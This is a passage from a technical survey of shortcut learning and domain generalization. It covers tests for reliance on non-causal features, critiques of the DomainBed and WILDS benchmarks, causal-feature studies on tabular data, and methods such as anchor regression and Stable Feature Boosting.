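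## Checking whether the model still uses the feature

Few of the methods described so far guarantee that a trained network ignores the shortcut. Ordinary test data usually can't show whether the network still uses it, because the shortcut works there too. Several methods test for reliance directly, but each can miss something.

### Four ways to measure reliance

The most direct test uses data in which the shortcut's link to the label is reversed. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) reports such tests on clinical data with planted shortcuts. When the shortcut was extremely strong, models trained in the ordinary way relied on it completely and did worse than chance on the reversed data. Models trained with methods designed for new environments did better, but still much worse than models trained in the ordinary way on data without the shortcut.

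A model can score well on reversed data by using the shortcut backwards, so high accuracy there doesn't prove that it ignores the shortcut. In the clinical tests, a comparison model with access to the test environment scored extremely well by relying on the reversed shortcut. It is safer to compare the model's accuracy on otherwise similar examples in which the shortcut points in opposite directions.

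Worst-group accuracy is the model's lowest accuracy on any group of test examples that share the same label and shortcut value. Measuring it requires only some examples of each combination, but a low score may have causes other than the model using the shortcut. For example, cows on beaches might be harder to recognise because they tend to stand farther from the camera. Small groups also give noisy results. If a group has 50 examples and the model's true accuracy on it is 80%, the standard error is 5.7 percentage points. The lowest of several noisy estimates is also, on average, below the true worst-group accuracy.

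The flip rate is the share of predictions that change when someone edits only the shortcut. If xᵢ′ is the edited version of example xᵢ, then

flip rate = (1/n) Σᵢ 1{predicted label for xᵢ ≠ predicted label for xᵢ′}

This is the closest of the four to the definition of counterfactual invariance, but it ignores changes in confidence. In the model that adds up evidence from digit and colour, if colour has slightly less weight than digit, switching the colour never changes the predicted label, so the flip rate is zero. But with weights of 1.1 for digit and 1 for colour, the switch can lower the probability of the predicted label from 89% to 52%. Measuring the average change in probability would reveal the problem. Clumsy edits can make the flip rate too high, because the model may react to traces of the editing. Making a similar edit to something irrelevant shows how much of the flip rate comes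 from these traces.

Decodability is how well a small classifier, called a probe, can predict the shortcut from the model's representation. If the shortcut agrees with the label 95% of the time, a probe can reach 95% accuracy on a representation that contains only the label, so the probe should be run separately on the examples with each label. Even then, a successful probe shows only that the information is present, and the last layer may give it no weight. A failed linear probe doesn't rule out nonlinear use either, as explained in the section on concept erasure. Similarly, experiments in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2022) indicate that removing all differences between environments from a representation is neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance in a new environment.

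### How averages hide reliance

Doctors insert a chest tube after diagnosing a collapsed lung, so a model can learn to look for the tube. In an invented test set of 1,000 X-rays, 80 patients have a collapsed lung and a tube, 20 have a collapsed lung without a tube, and 900 have neither. A model that only checks for a tube is right 98% of the time. Its accuracy is 80% on collapsed lungs and 100% on the rest, so even the average over the two classes is 90%. But it misses all 20 untreated patients, the ones a doctor most needs it to find.

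Averaging over classes can also cancel errors that point in opposite directions, as happened with the actors' names in film reviews.

A whole benchmark can hide reliance in the same way. When researchers compare many models, those with higher accuracy on data like the training data usually also have higher accuracy in a new environment. This pattern is called "accuracy on the line", and people have often taken it as evidence that harmful shortcuts are rare. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, tested that interpretation in three steps:

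1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on each dataset and record which examples from the new environment each one classifies correctly.
2. Search for a large subset of those examples on which the models with higher ordinary accuracy do worse.
3. Check the result on models that played no part in the search.

For chest X-rays from a new source, the correlation between the two accuracies was 0.86 on the full test set and −0.60 on a subset with about three-quarters of the images. The table shows the largest subset they found in each dataset with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower:

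| Dataset | Test examples | Largest subset | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tissue slides, one hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Photographs from a new collection | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tissue slides, another hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Camera traps | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

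A search for negative correlations tends to find some by chance, so the third step matters. The reversal also appeared, though it was weaker, when the search and the check used different families of network. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. The examples that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the reversal.

Shortcuts may not be the only explanation. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant "nuisance" features can also make the correlation negative. In the X-ray subset, the clearest clinical difference was modest: 68% of patients had a condition in the "Pleural Other" category, compared with 61% in the full set. The experiments show convincingly that averages can hide a reversal, but they rarely identify the feature responsible.

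### Choosing settings without giving away the answer

Nearly every method in this field has settings to choose, such as the weight λ of a penalty or when to stop training. People normally pick the settings with the best accuracy on validation data, but this can select a model that still uses the non-causal features.

In the three-variable example, IRMv1's training error rises steadily with λ because the penalty makes the model rely less on a non-causal feature that helps prediction in the training environments. Validation data from the same environments would show nearly the same errors, so choosing the λ with the lowest validation error would give λ = 0, which is ordinary training.

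Validation data with the shortcut reversed leads to the right choice of model, but it also shows which feature to ignore. In the test environment of Colored MNIST, the digit agrees with the label 75% of the time and the colour agrees 10% of the time. On 20 labeled pictures, a rule that follows the digit would get about 15 right and one that follows the colour about two, which is enough to choose between them without any invariance penalty. Someone who has such pictures could also train on them, for instance by refitting the last layer, so a fair comparison must let the ordinary model use them too.

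A compromise is to hold out each training environment in turn, train on the others, and choose the settings with the best average accuracy on the held-out environments. This helps only if the shortcut varies among the training environments much as it will in use. With two training environments, this method can't tune an invariance penalty, because each run trains on only one environment. In the three-variable example, ordinary least squares on a single environment has a penalty of zero, so every λ gives the same model.

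Krueger and colleagues, who proposed risk extrapolation, suggested choosing settings on a separate dataset, which works if the two datasets are similar enough. Another idea is to estimate accuracy in the new environment without labels, but according to *ODP Bench* (2025), most current methods work on artificial corruptions and generally fail on natural changes.

### DomainBed and WILDS

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, showed how much the selection rule matters. They argue that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete. Their test suite, DomainBed, contains seven image datasets:

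- Colored MNIST and Rotated MNIST, two artificial variants of the handwritten digits
- PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet, which mix photographs with other styles such as sketches and clip art
- VLCS, which combines four collections of photographs
- Terra Incognita, drawn from the camera-trap pictures of Beery and colleagues

"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" compared ordinary training with eight other methods, including IRM, Group DRO and several that match features across environments. It tried 20 random combinations of settings for each method and test environment, and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in all. It chose settings by each of three rules: accuracy on held-out data from the training environments, accuracy on each training environment held out in turn, and accuracy on data from the test environment. The paper describes the last rule as an invalid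 way to benchmark methods, and limits it to 20 evaluations on the test environment per method.

Under every rule, no method beat the average accuracy of ordinary training by more than one point. Ordinary training also beat the best earlier published results on the four datasets where they made that comparison, which they attribute mainly to a larger network, stronger augmentation and careful tuning. These are the accuracies for ordinary training and IRM, in per cent, with the six datasets other than Colored MNIST averaged:

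| Data used to choose settings | Ordinary, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST | Ordinary, other six | IRM, other six |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training environments | 52.0 | 51.8 | 69.5 | 68.4 |
| Each training environment in turn | 34.2 | 36.3 | 68.7 | 67.3 |
| Test environment | 58.5 | 70.2 | 70.7 | 69.0 |

IRM has a large advantage only on Colored MNIST when the settings are chosen using the test environment. That result puts its average over all seven datasets slightly ahead (69.2% against 68.9%), although its average over the other six is nearly two points lower.

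The 52% accuracy for ordinary training on Colored MNIST is an average over three test environments, and the model fails in one of them. Colour agrees with the label in 90%, 80% and 10% of the pictures in the three environments, and DomainBed tests on each after training on the other two. When the model is tested on the 10% environment, colour agrees with the label in 85% of its training pictures, so it should follow colour and be right about 10% of the time. In the other two cases, colour agrees with the label in only about half of the training pictures, so the model should follow the digit and be right about 75% of the time. These three expected accuracies average 53%.

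Results depend on which environments a benchmark includes. Salaudeen and Koyejo added a fourth environment to Colored MNIST. Accuracy in the worst environment stayed far from the median when colour agreed with the label 70% of the time in the new environment, but came much closer when it agreed 20% of the time. This makes sense, because at 20% the digit is a better guide than colour whichever three environments are used for training.

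WILDS, a 2021 suite, replaces artificial changes with natural ones in ten datasets from real applications, such as satellite pictures and tissue slides from different hospitals. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) says the main lesson of WILDS is that large performance gaps remain on natural changes, even for methods that excel on artificial ones. It also attributes most of the gains published before DomainBed to inconsistent testing. In 2025, Salaudeen and colleagues summarised several studies as suggesting that no method consistently beats ordinary training on either DomainBed or WILDS. Yoshida and Slavakis wrote the same year that the successors of IRMv1 often fail to beat a well-tuned ordinary model.

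*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) criticizes DomainBed's rules for not addressing pretrained weights. Most DomainBed models start from a network already trained on a large set of labeled pictures, some of which may resemble the test environment.

### Do the benchmarks test the claim?

A method for ignoring shortcuts can only show a benefit where using the shortcut does harm. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that, except in Colored MNIST, the environments in DomainBed change the pictures but probably not the link between a picture and its label. *Spawrious* (2023) similarly objects that the test pictures in FMoW, the satellite dataset in WILDS, are several years newer than the training pictures but do not reverse the correlations found in training.

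How far must a shortcut weaken before using it does harm? Suppose the label is 1 or −1, and a causal feature and a shortcut each equal the label plus Gaussian noise with variance 1. Ordinary training weights them equally. In a new environment, the shortcut equals some multiple of the label plus the same noise:

| Multiple in the new environment | Model using both features | Model using the causal feature |
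| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (as in training) | 92% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 86% | 84% |
| 0 | 76% | 84% |
| −1 | 50% | 84% |

The two models are equally accurate when the multiple is about 0.41. The shortcut can therefore lose more than half its strength and still be worth using. On a benchmark with a multiple of 0.5, the model that relies on the shortcut would score higher.

*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (2024) gives one such condition, which requires the non-causal correlation to reverse in the new environment or become weak enough relative to the noise. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a change of environment to reveal reliance on non-causal features, and prove that accuracy on the line disappears when these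 conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they audited still show accuracy on the line. They call these datasets misspecified for testing robustness to shortcuts, and recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, to build better ones. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) also advises against averaging results across datasets.

A similar dispute concerns tables of named variables. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, found no advantage for causal features. *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) replies that in Nastl and Hardt's data, the links between the non-causal features and the target barely change across domains.

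The criticism of the benchmarks is sound, but it doesn't show that the methods work. On Colored MNIST, which does reverse the shortcut, IRM's advantage disappeared when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose its settings without data from the test environment. Also, if we keep only the datasets in which shortcuts do harm, we can't use them to estimate how often shortcuts do harm in practice. The hidden subsets suggest that a dataset can show accuracy on the line and still contain harmful shortcuts, since a shortcut may help with most examples from a new environment and mislead the model on the rest.

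### Measuring invariance itself

Accuracy depends on the particular test data, so Tang and Liu (2024), in *CRIC*, propose a score for the invariance of a representation Φ. For two environments e and e′, they define

q(e, e′) = E_{e′}[E_{e′}(Y | Φ(X)) · ρ(X)]

The inner expectation is the average label in e′ given the features, and ρ(X) is the probability of input X in e divided by its probability in e′. Multiplying by ρ makes the inputs from e′ count as if they came from e. If Φ is invariant, q(e, e′) equals q(e, e), which is the average label in e. CRIC adds up the squared differences between q(e, e′) and q(e, e) over all pairs of environments, then divides by the same sum for the raw input.

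Ordinary training always scores 1 on this measure, and a perfectly invariant representation scores 0. Tang and Liu acknowledge that a representation that outputs the same value for every input can also score 0, so the score is informative only alongside accuracy.

A more serious problem is that the formula for estimating the score uses one classifier for all environments instead of a separate average label for each. If the values of ρ are exact, reweighting gives that classifier the same average output in e′ as in e, whichever features it uses, so with unlimited data the estimated differences are all zero, for the raw input as well as for Φ. Fitting the average label separately in each environment would avoid this, but ρ would still be hard to estimate for images and undefined for inputs that never occur in e′.

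A simpler check is to group examples by the model's output and see whether each group has the same proportion of each label in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues did this on Colored MNIST.

### A test protocol

1. **Name the shortcut and prepare the tests.** Before training, set aside ordinary test data, data with the shortcut reversed, and pairs of examples that differ only in the shortcut. Nobody should use any of these to choose settings.
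2. **Fix the selection rule.** Decide which validation data will determine the settings and how many combinations to try. Apply the same rule to an ordinarily trained model, and let it use any reversed examples that the other method uses.
3. **Test the test.** Check that the ordinary model does clearly worse on the reversed data. If it doesn't, the comparison cannot show whether a method removes reliance on the shortcut.
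4. **Report every group.** Give the accuracy and margin of error for each combination of label and shortcut value, as well as the average. Repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of settings, with new random seeds.
5. **Edit the shortcut.** Report the flip rate and the average change in probability, and compare both with the effect of an irrelevant edit. If none of 300 independent pairs flips, the true flip rate is below 1% with about 95% confidence.
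6. **Look for the cause of any remaining gap.** Probe the representation separately within each label. If the shortcut is decodable, try refitting the last layer on balanced data, then repeat steps 4 and 5 on fresh test data.

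## Deciding whether to discard non-causal features at all

A model can pass all these tests and still be the wrong one to use, because it is less accurate wherever the non-causal features would have stayed predictive. The argument for accepting this loss depends on a guarantee about the model's worst-case performance.

### The worst-case guarantee

Let Q be the set of all distributions that can result from interventions on the inputs, however large, that leave the label's own equation alone. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018) explain in *Anchor regression* that, in a linear causal model, the causal coefficients solve

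minimise over b: the maximum over F in Q of E_F[(Y − bᵀX)²]

Suppose someone sets every input by intervention. Let β contain the true causal coefficients, with zeros for inputs that are not causes, and let x be the chosen input values. The expected squared error of a linear rule with coefficients b is the variance of the label's noise plus ((β − b)ᵀx)². If b differs from β, some choice of x makes this error arbitrarily large, while the causal rule's error never exceeds the noise variance.

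According to Nastl and Hardt, the guarantee for the causal rule assumes that the inputs include all the causes of the label, that the mechanism producing the label is the same as in training, and that the new environment differs from training only by interventions on the inputs. Even then, the guarantee covers only the worst case, so the causal rule can do worse than one that also uses non-causal features in most of the environments a model will meet.

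### What the guarantee costs under milder shifts

In the three-variable example, where X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂, keep s at 10 and let X₂ = cY + noise with variance 1. In training, c is 1. The pooled rule puts weights of 1/16 on X₁ and 15/16 on X₂, and its squared error is

10(15/16)²(1 − c)² + 10(1 − 15c/16)² + (15/16)²

| c | Pooled rule | Causal rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 17 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 4.7 | 10 |
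| 1 (as in training) | 0.92 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5.9 | 10 |
| 0 | 20 | 10 |
| −1 | 74 | 10 |

The two rules are equally good when c is about 0.31 or 1.75, and the pooled rule is better between those values. The link between Y and X₂ can therefore weaken by about two-thirds, or strengthen by about three-quarters, before discarding X₂ becomes the better choice.

The range of possible shifts also determines which rule is best in the worst case. If c can be zero, X₂ can be pure noise, in which case no rule has an error below 10. The causal rule has an error of 10 at every c, so it is the safest choice, even if the interventions can't be arbitrarily large. But if c always stays between 0.5 and 1, the causal rule is a poor choice even for a very cautious user. Weights of about 0.33 on X₁ and 1.11 on X₂ keep the error at or below 3.3 over that range, while the pooled rule's error reaches 5.9.

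### Sixteen tests on real tables

Nastl and Hardt tested whether causal features help in practice on 16 classification tasks, covering health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each task has a natural change of environment between training and testing. These are five of them, with the number of features in each selection:

| Label | New environment | All | Arguably causal | Causal |
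| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diabetes | Racial groups other than white | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| High income | New England | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Unemployment | People without a high school diploma | 26 | 21 | 11 |
| Voting | The American South | 54 | 36 | 8 |
| Death in hospital | Patients insured by Medicare | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |

Nastl and Hardt consulted published research, government sources and a medical practitioner to classify the features. They called a feature causal only if it almost certainly affects the label and the reverse is hard to argue. The "arguably causal" selection adds features that both affect the label and are affected by it, as well as features whose effect on the label is plausible but uncertain. In some tasks they also identified anti-causal features, which the label almost certainly affects.

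For diabetes, the four causal features were education, sex, marital status and having smoked at least 100 cigarettes. The 13 additional arguably causal features included weight, diet, drinking and exercise, which influence the risk of diabetes but which people also change after a diagnosis. Six features were anti-causal, including high blood pressure, heart disease and health insurance. Health insurance is in this group because the cost of treatment gives people with diabetes a reason to get insured. The other two features were the state and the year of the survey.

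For each selection, Nastl and Hardt trained boosted trees, several kinds of neural network and robust methods such as Group DRO. On the eight tasks with enough training environments, they also trained causal methods, including IRM and risk extrapolation (REx). They tried 50 combinations of settings per method and chose among them using validation data from the training environments. In total, they trained 42,000 models for the main comparison.

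In all 16 tasks, models using all the features had the highest accuracy in both the training environments and the new one, up to the margin of error. Models using the arguably causal features were also more accurate than those using only the causal features in all 16 tasks. Accuracy dropped less from the training environments to the new one when models used all the features than when they used only the causal ones, and the difference was significant in seven tasks. The drop was clearly smaller with the causal features in only one task, predicting death in hospital, where the models using them predicted the more common outcome for everyone.

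Most surprisingly, in all five tasks with anti-causal features, adding them to the causal or arguably causal ones improved accuracy in the new environment. This happened even though models using only anti-causal features were no better than always guessing the more common label, and in two of the tasks did extremely badly in the new environment.

IRM, REx and the other methods that look for causes or invariance automatically did not beat ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features in any of the eight tasks. Invariant causal prediction (ICP) ran on six tasks and selected features as causes in only one, unemployment. One of the two features it selected was whether the person had worked in the last week, which Nastl and Hardt consider an effect of unemployment.

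They then checked whether how they had sorted the features could explain the result. They added or removed single features and, in 14 tasks, tried 500 random selections. Smaller selections beat the full set in only one task, predicting whether a student will answer a question correctly at a different school. All the selections that did better left out the skill the question tests, which is about as clear a cause as any in the study. The mix of skills varied greatly between schools, so the model may have learned too much from the mix in its training schools.

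Nastl and Hardt write that their findings "don't contradict the theory". They conclude that its assumptions probably fail in data of this kind, and that supporters of causal methods should now produce real datasets on which the methods succeed. They suggest, as one explanation, that the environments may be little more than reweightings of one another. If only the mix of inputs changes, the rule with the fewest errors stays the same, and a flexible model that uses all the features can come close to that rule.

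Using only four or five features severely limits a model, whichever features they are, and in seven tasks the causal models did little more than predict the more common label. The differences between selections were also sometimes small. For diabetes, every selection had an accuracy of roughly 82% to 84% in the new environment, as did always predicting the more common label. The larger arguably causal selections make a fairer comparison. They never did best, but in 15 of the 16 tasks their drop in accuracy was indistinguishable from the drop when using all features.

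Each task also tests only one shift, so even 16 tasks are weak evidence about the worst case. Nastl and Hardt also ran simulations in which they could vary the shift, and models using all features usually still performed best. Models restricted to causal features did better only when the shift was strong and affected the anti-causal features alone.

They name two real cases in which causal methods might do better. In the first, the pneumonia model learned to treat asthma as protective. In the second, hospital records moved to a new computer system in 2008, and models trained on the raw measurements from 2001 and 2002 became much less accurate. Models stayed accurate if experts had first grouped the different recordings of each quantity into one clinical concept. The second case is weak evidence for causal features, because grouping helps whenever a quantity keeps its meaning, whether or not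 it causes the label.

### Whether the causal features were stable

*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* examines the three tasks in which using all features had the largest advantage: income, voting and public health insurance. It uses Nastl and Hardt's measurements of how much each feature's link to the label changed between environments. Many of the largest changes were in features they had classified as causal or arguably causal. For income, these included race and place of birth. For many of the other features, the link changed little or not at all.

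The reply concludes that Nastl and Hardt either misclassified some features or lacked data on hidden common causes, but large changes in a single feature's link to the label can occur without either problem. The guarantee requires the label's link to all of its causes together to be stable, while these measurements take one feature at a time. For example, if education and place of birth both affect income, and migrants to one region are better educated than migrants to another, the link between birthplace and income will differ between the regions even if the mechanism behind income is the same.

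The reply also includes a simulation, with the label given by

y = ax + s·bᵀr + noise

The causal feature is x, and r is a set of features that the paper calls non-causal. In training, s is 1. A regression on all the features has lower test error than a regression on x alone if s is still 1 in the test data, but higher error if s is −1. If x and r are independent, the two regressions break even at s = 1/2.

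The simulation is odd as a causal model because the features r appear in the equation for y, which makes them causes of y by the usual definition. Reversing s also changes the label's mechanism, which the guarantee requires to stay fixed. The simulation illustrates that an unstable feature can do harm, but it adds no evidence about causes.

The reply is convincing on the narrower point that these datasets contain many stable non-causal features, which there is no reason to discard. But this hardly conflicts with Nastl and Hardt, who also say that the assumptions fail. For someone with a similar table of data, both papers support using all the features unless there is a specific reason to distrust one.

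### When a cause is missing from the data

Tables like these rarely record every cause of the label. Zuo and Wang (2026) show in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* how a missing cause can make a non-causal feature valuable and also make the causal rule fragile. In their example, all noise terms have variance 1:

- C₁ and C₂ = independent noise
- Y = C₁ + C₂ + noise
- X = C₁ − C₂ + noise

C₁ and C₂ both cause Y, but nobody records C₁. X has no effect on Y, but it carries information about C₁, so it can serve as a proxy. A rule that predicts Y from C₂ alone has a squared error of 2, and adding X lowers the error to 1.5.

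Suppose the average of C₁ rises by 2 in a new environment. The error of the rule that uses only C₂ triples to 6, because C₂ doesn't reflect the change. With X, the error rises only to 2.5, because X also rises and the rule accounts for half of the change. In this case, the non-causal feature makes the prediction more robust.

Disturbing X directly has the opposite effect. If X gains extra noise with variance v, the error of the rule that uses it becomes 1.5 + v/4, which exceeds 2 when v is above 2. Whether to keep X therefore depends on which part of the system is likely to change. If the average of C₁ varied between the training environments, an invariance test would not help, because no subset of C₂ and X would pass it.

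### Anchor regression

The pooled rule and the causal rule are two ends of a range, and anchor regression lets the user choose a point in between. It needs an "anchor" A, a variable recorded in training that produces differences in the data without itself depending on the inputs or the label. The anchor can simply be the environment. With P_A for the part of a quantity that a linear regression on A can predict, and all variables centred at zero, Rothenhäusler and colleagues minimise

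E[((Y − bᵀX) − P_A(Y − bᵀX))²] + γE[(P_A(Y − bᵀX))²]

The first term is the error left after removing whatever A can predict, and the second is the error that A can predict. If A is the environment, the second term measures how far the average error in each environment is from zero. The parameter γ sets its weight:

- At γ = 0, differences between the anchor's values don't count at all. This is the same as adjusting for A.
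- At γ = 1, the two terms add up to the ordinary squared error, so the result is ordinary least squares.
- As γ grows without limit, the result approaches instrumental variables regression. This standard method in economics uses only the variation that A produces, and it recovers the causal coefficients if A affects the label solely through the inputs and has no connection to hidden causes.

A variant of the three-variable example shows what lies between. Let all noise have variance 1, and let the environment shift the average of X₂ up by 2 in one half of the data and down by 2 in the other. The best weight on X₂ is then 1/(2 + 4γ), and X₁ gets the rest:

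| γ | Weight on X₂ | Error, shifts of 2 | Error, shifts of 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 9.50 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 1.72 |
| 9 | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| No limit | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each value of γ is best for a particular size of shift. In this example, γ = 9 suits shifts three times (√9) as large as those in training. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove more generally that anchor regression minimises the worst-case error over shifts up to a strength set by γ. If A also affects the label directly, anchor regression can't recover the causal coefficients, but it still gives some protection against larger shifts of the kind that A produced in training.

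Anchor regression takes about as much computation as ordinary regression. It multiplies by √γ the part of each variable that A predicts, leaves the rest unchanged and runs least squares. But it responds only to shifts in averages. In the original three-variable example, the environments differ in variance and every average is zero, so anchor regression with the environment as anchor returns the pooled rule for every γ.

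The user also has to choose γ, and choosing it with data from the training environments may result in no protection. Zuo and Wang used cross-validation to choose γ for a dataset of bicycle rentals, with each day as an environment, and got γ = 1, which is ordinary least squares, every time.

### Adapting unstable features to the new environment

A feature whose link to the label has reversed is still informative to someone who knows about the reversal. In the test environment of Colored MNIST, betting against the colour is right 90% of the time, compared with 75% for a perfect digit reader. Eastwood and colleagues (2023), in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, propose a way to use such features without any labels from the new environment, called Stable Feature Boosting:

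1. Train one predictor on stable features and a separate one on unstable features.
2. In the new environment, use the stable predictor to guess a label for each example.
3. Retrain the unstable predictor on these guesses, correcting for the fact that some are wrong.
4. Combine the two predictions.

The coloured digits illustrate the correction in the third step. The guesses from digit shape are right 75% of the time. If colour agrees with the true label 10% of the time, it agrees with the guesses 0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 30% of the time. Since we can observe the 30% and know the 75% from training, we can solve for the 10%. The combined predictor then follows the reversed colour and is right 90% of the time, although the guesses it learned from were right only 75%.

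This calculation requires the two predictors' errors to be independent among examples with the same label. Eastwood and colleagues assume this. They also assume that the probability of each label given the stable features is the same in every environment, and that the stable features carry at least some information about the label in the new one. They prove that, under these assumptions and with enough unlabelled data, the method finds the best combination of the two predictors. Even a stable predictor that is barely better than chance works in principle, though a weak one needs far more data.

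The independence assumption fails if the two sets of features share a source of error. If blurred photographs cause errors in both the shape predictor and the background predictor, their mistakes will coincide, and the background will look more reliable than it is. The method also needs stable features to start with. If training with a method such as IRM has left the "stable" predictor partly reliant on the shortcut, retraining on its predictions makes the combined model rely on the shortcut even more.

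### Choosing features for each environment

Zuo and Wang propose a more limited adaptation that keeps the trained predictors fixed and only chooses between them. They fit one predictor for each candidate subset of features, using the pooled training data, and measure its error in each training environment. They then train a selector to predict which subset will do best from a summary of the inputs, such as their averages, spreads and correlations. In a new environment, the selector needs only a batch of unlabelled inputs. For example, if X has become much noisier than it was in training, the selector can choose a predictor that doesn't use it.

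The bicycle task was to predict hourly rentals from four weather variables on days the model had not seen. The selector had a mean squared error of 33.8, against 35.1 for ordinary least squares and 47.4 for ICP, which found no causes and so predicted the average. A model that let every coefficient vary with the summary had a lower error than all three, at 30.4. On census data from American states, the selector improved on ordinary regression by less than half a per cent, which is small compared with the variation between groups of states.

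But letting every coefficient vary is riskier. With a simple summary of the inputs, the flexible model had a squared error of 24.1 in Alaska, whose summary was far outside the range of the other states. The selector's error there was 0.89, still slightly worse than ordinary regression's 0.78.

Unlabelled data can't always show whether to discard non-causal features. In the example with the missing cause, extra noise in C₁ makes X a better predictor of Y, while extra noise in X itself makes it a worse one. Both changes increase the variance of X by the same amount and leave the other recorded inputs unchanged. Zuo and Wang point out that the inputs therefore have the same distribution in both cases, so no rule based only on the inputs can be right in both. Their selector also can learn to drop the proxy only if its training environments include some where the proxy fails.

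### Shift, control and cost

In the break-even calculation, the choice depends on how likely the link between Y and X₂ is to change in a new environment. If the link either stays as it was in training or reverses, the causal rule is better on average only if the chance of a reversal is above 12.5%. If the link might vanish but never reverse, the chance of it vanishing has to be above 48%. Estimating these chances requires knowledge of the subject more than data. Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* that a few training environments are not enough to verify the conditions that would guarantee success in new ones.

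The chance of a reversal depends heavily on who controls the feature. Nobody sets a patient's blood pressure to mislead a model that predicts diabetes, so its link to diabetes will probably change slowly. A lender that uses a formula has to expect applicants who learn it to change whatever is easy to change. Similarly, training a language model against a reward model changes whatever features of its outputs most easily raise the reward. In such cases the past strength of the link is a poor guide to its future strength, and the worst case deserves much more weight. Control can also be a reason to keep a feature. A factory that keeps the lighting over its conveyor belt constant can safely let a model depend on that lighting, as long as nobody moves the model to another factory.

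Sometimes the people who use a model control whether a non-causal feature stays predictive. In the pneumonia case, a hospital that followed the model's advice would have broken the link between asthma and survival, so even a long and stable history would not have shown that the link would last.

The threshold can change a lot depending on how much harm errors do. If errors do ten times as much harm when the link has reversed, the causal rule becomes the better choice once the chance of a reversal exceeds 1.4%, instead of 12.5%. Errors are likely to do this extra harm when they fall on one group, such as the untreated patients in the chest-tube example. Average error is a reasonable guide for forecasting bicycle rentals, where a day of poor predictions does little harm.

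Whether to discard non-causal features also depends on how soon true labels arrive. If they arrive within days, a jump in squared error from 0.92 to 74 will show up in a handful of examples, and someone can switch to the causal rule or retrain. If the label is survival after ten years, the errors can go unnoticed for most of that time.

When labels are slow to arrive, running both rules and tracking how much their predictions differ can give an earlier warning. In the three-variable example at s = 10, the mean squared difference between the predictions is 9.7 in training and rises to 45 if the link reverses. If the link vanishes, the difference stays at 9.7 but the variance of X₂ falls from 21 to 1, so that variance also needs watching.
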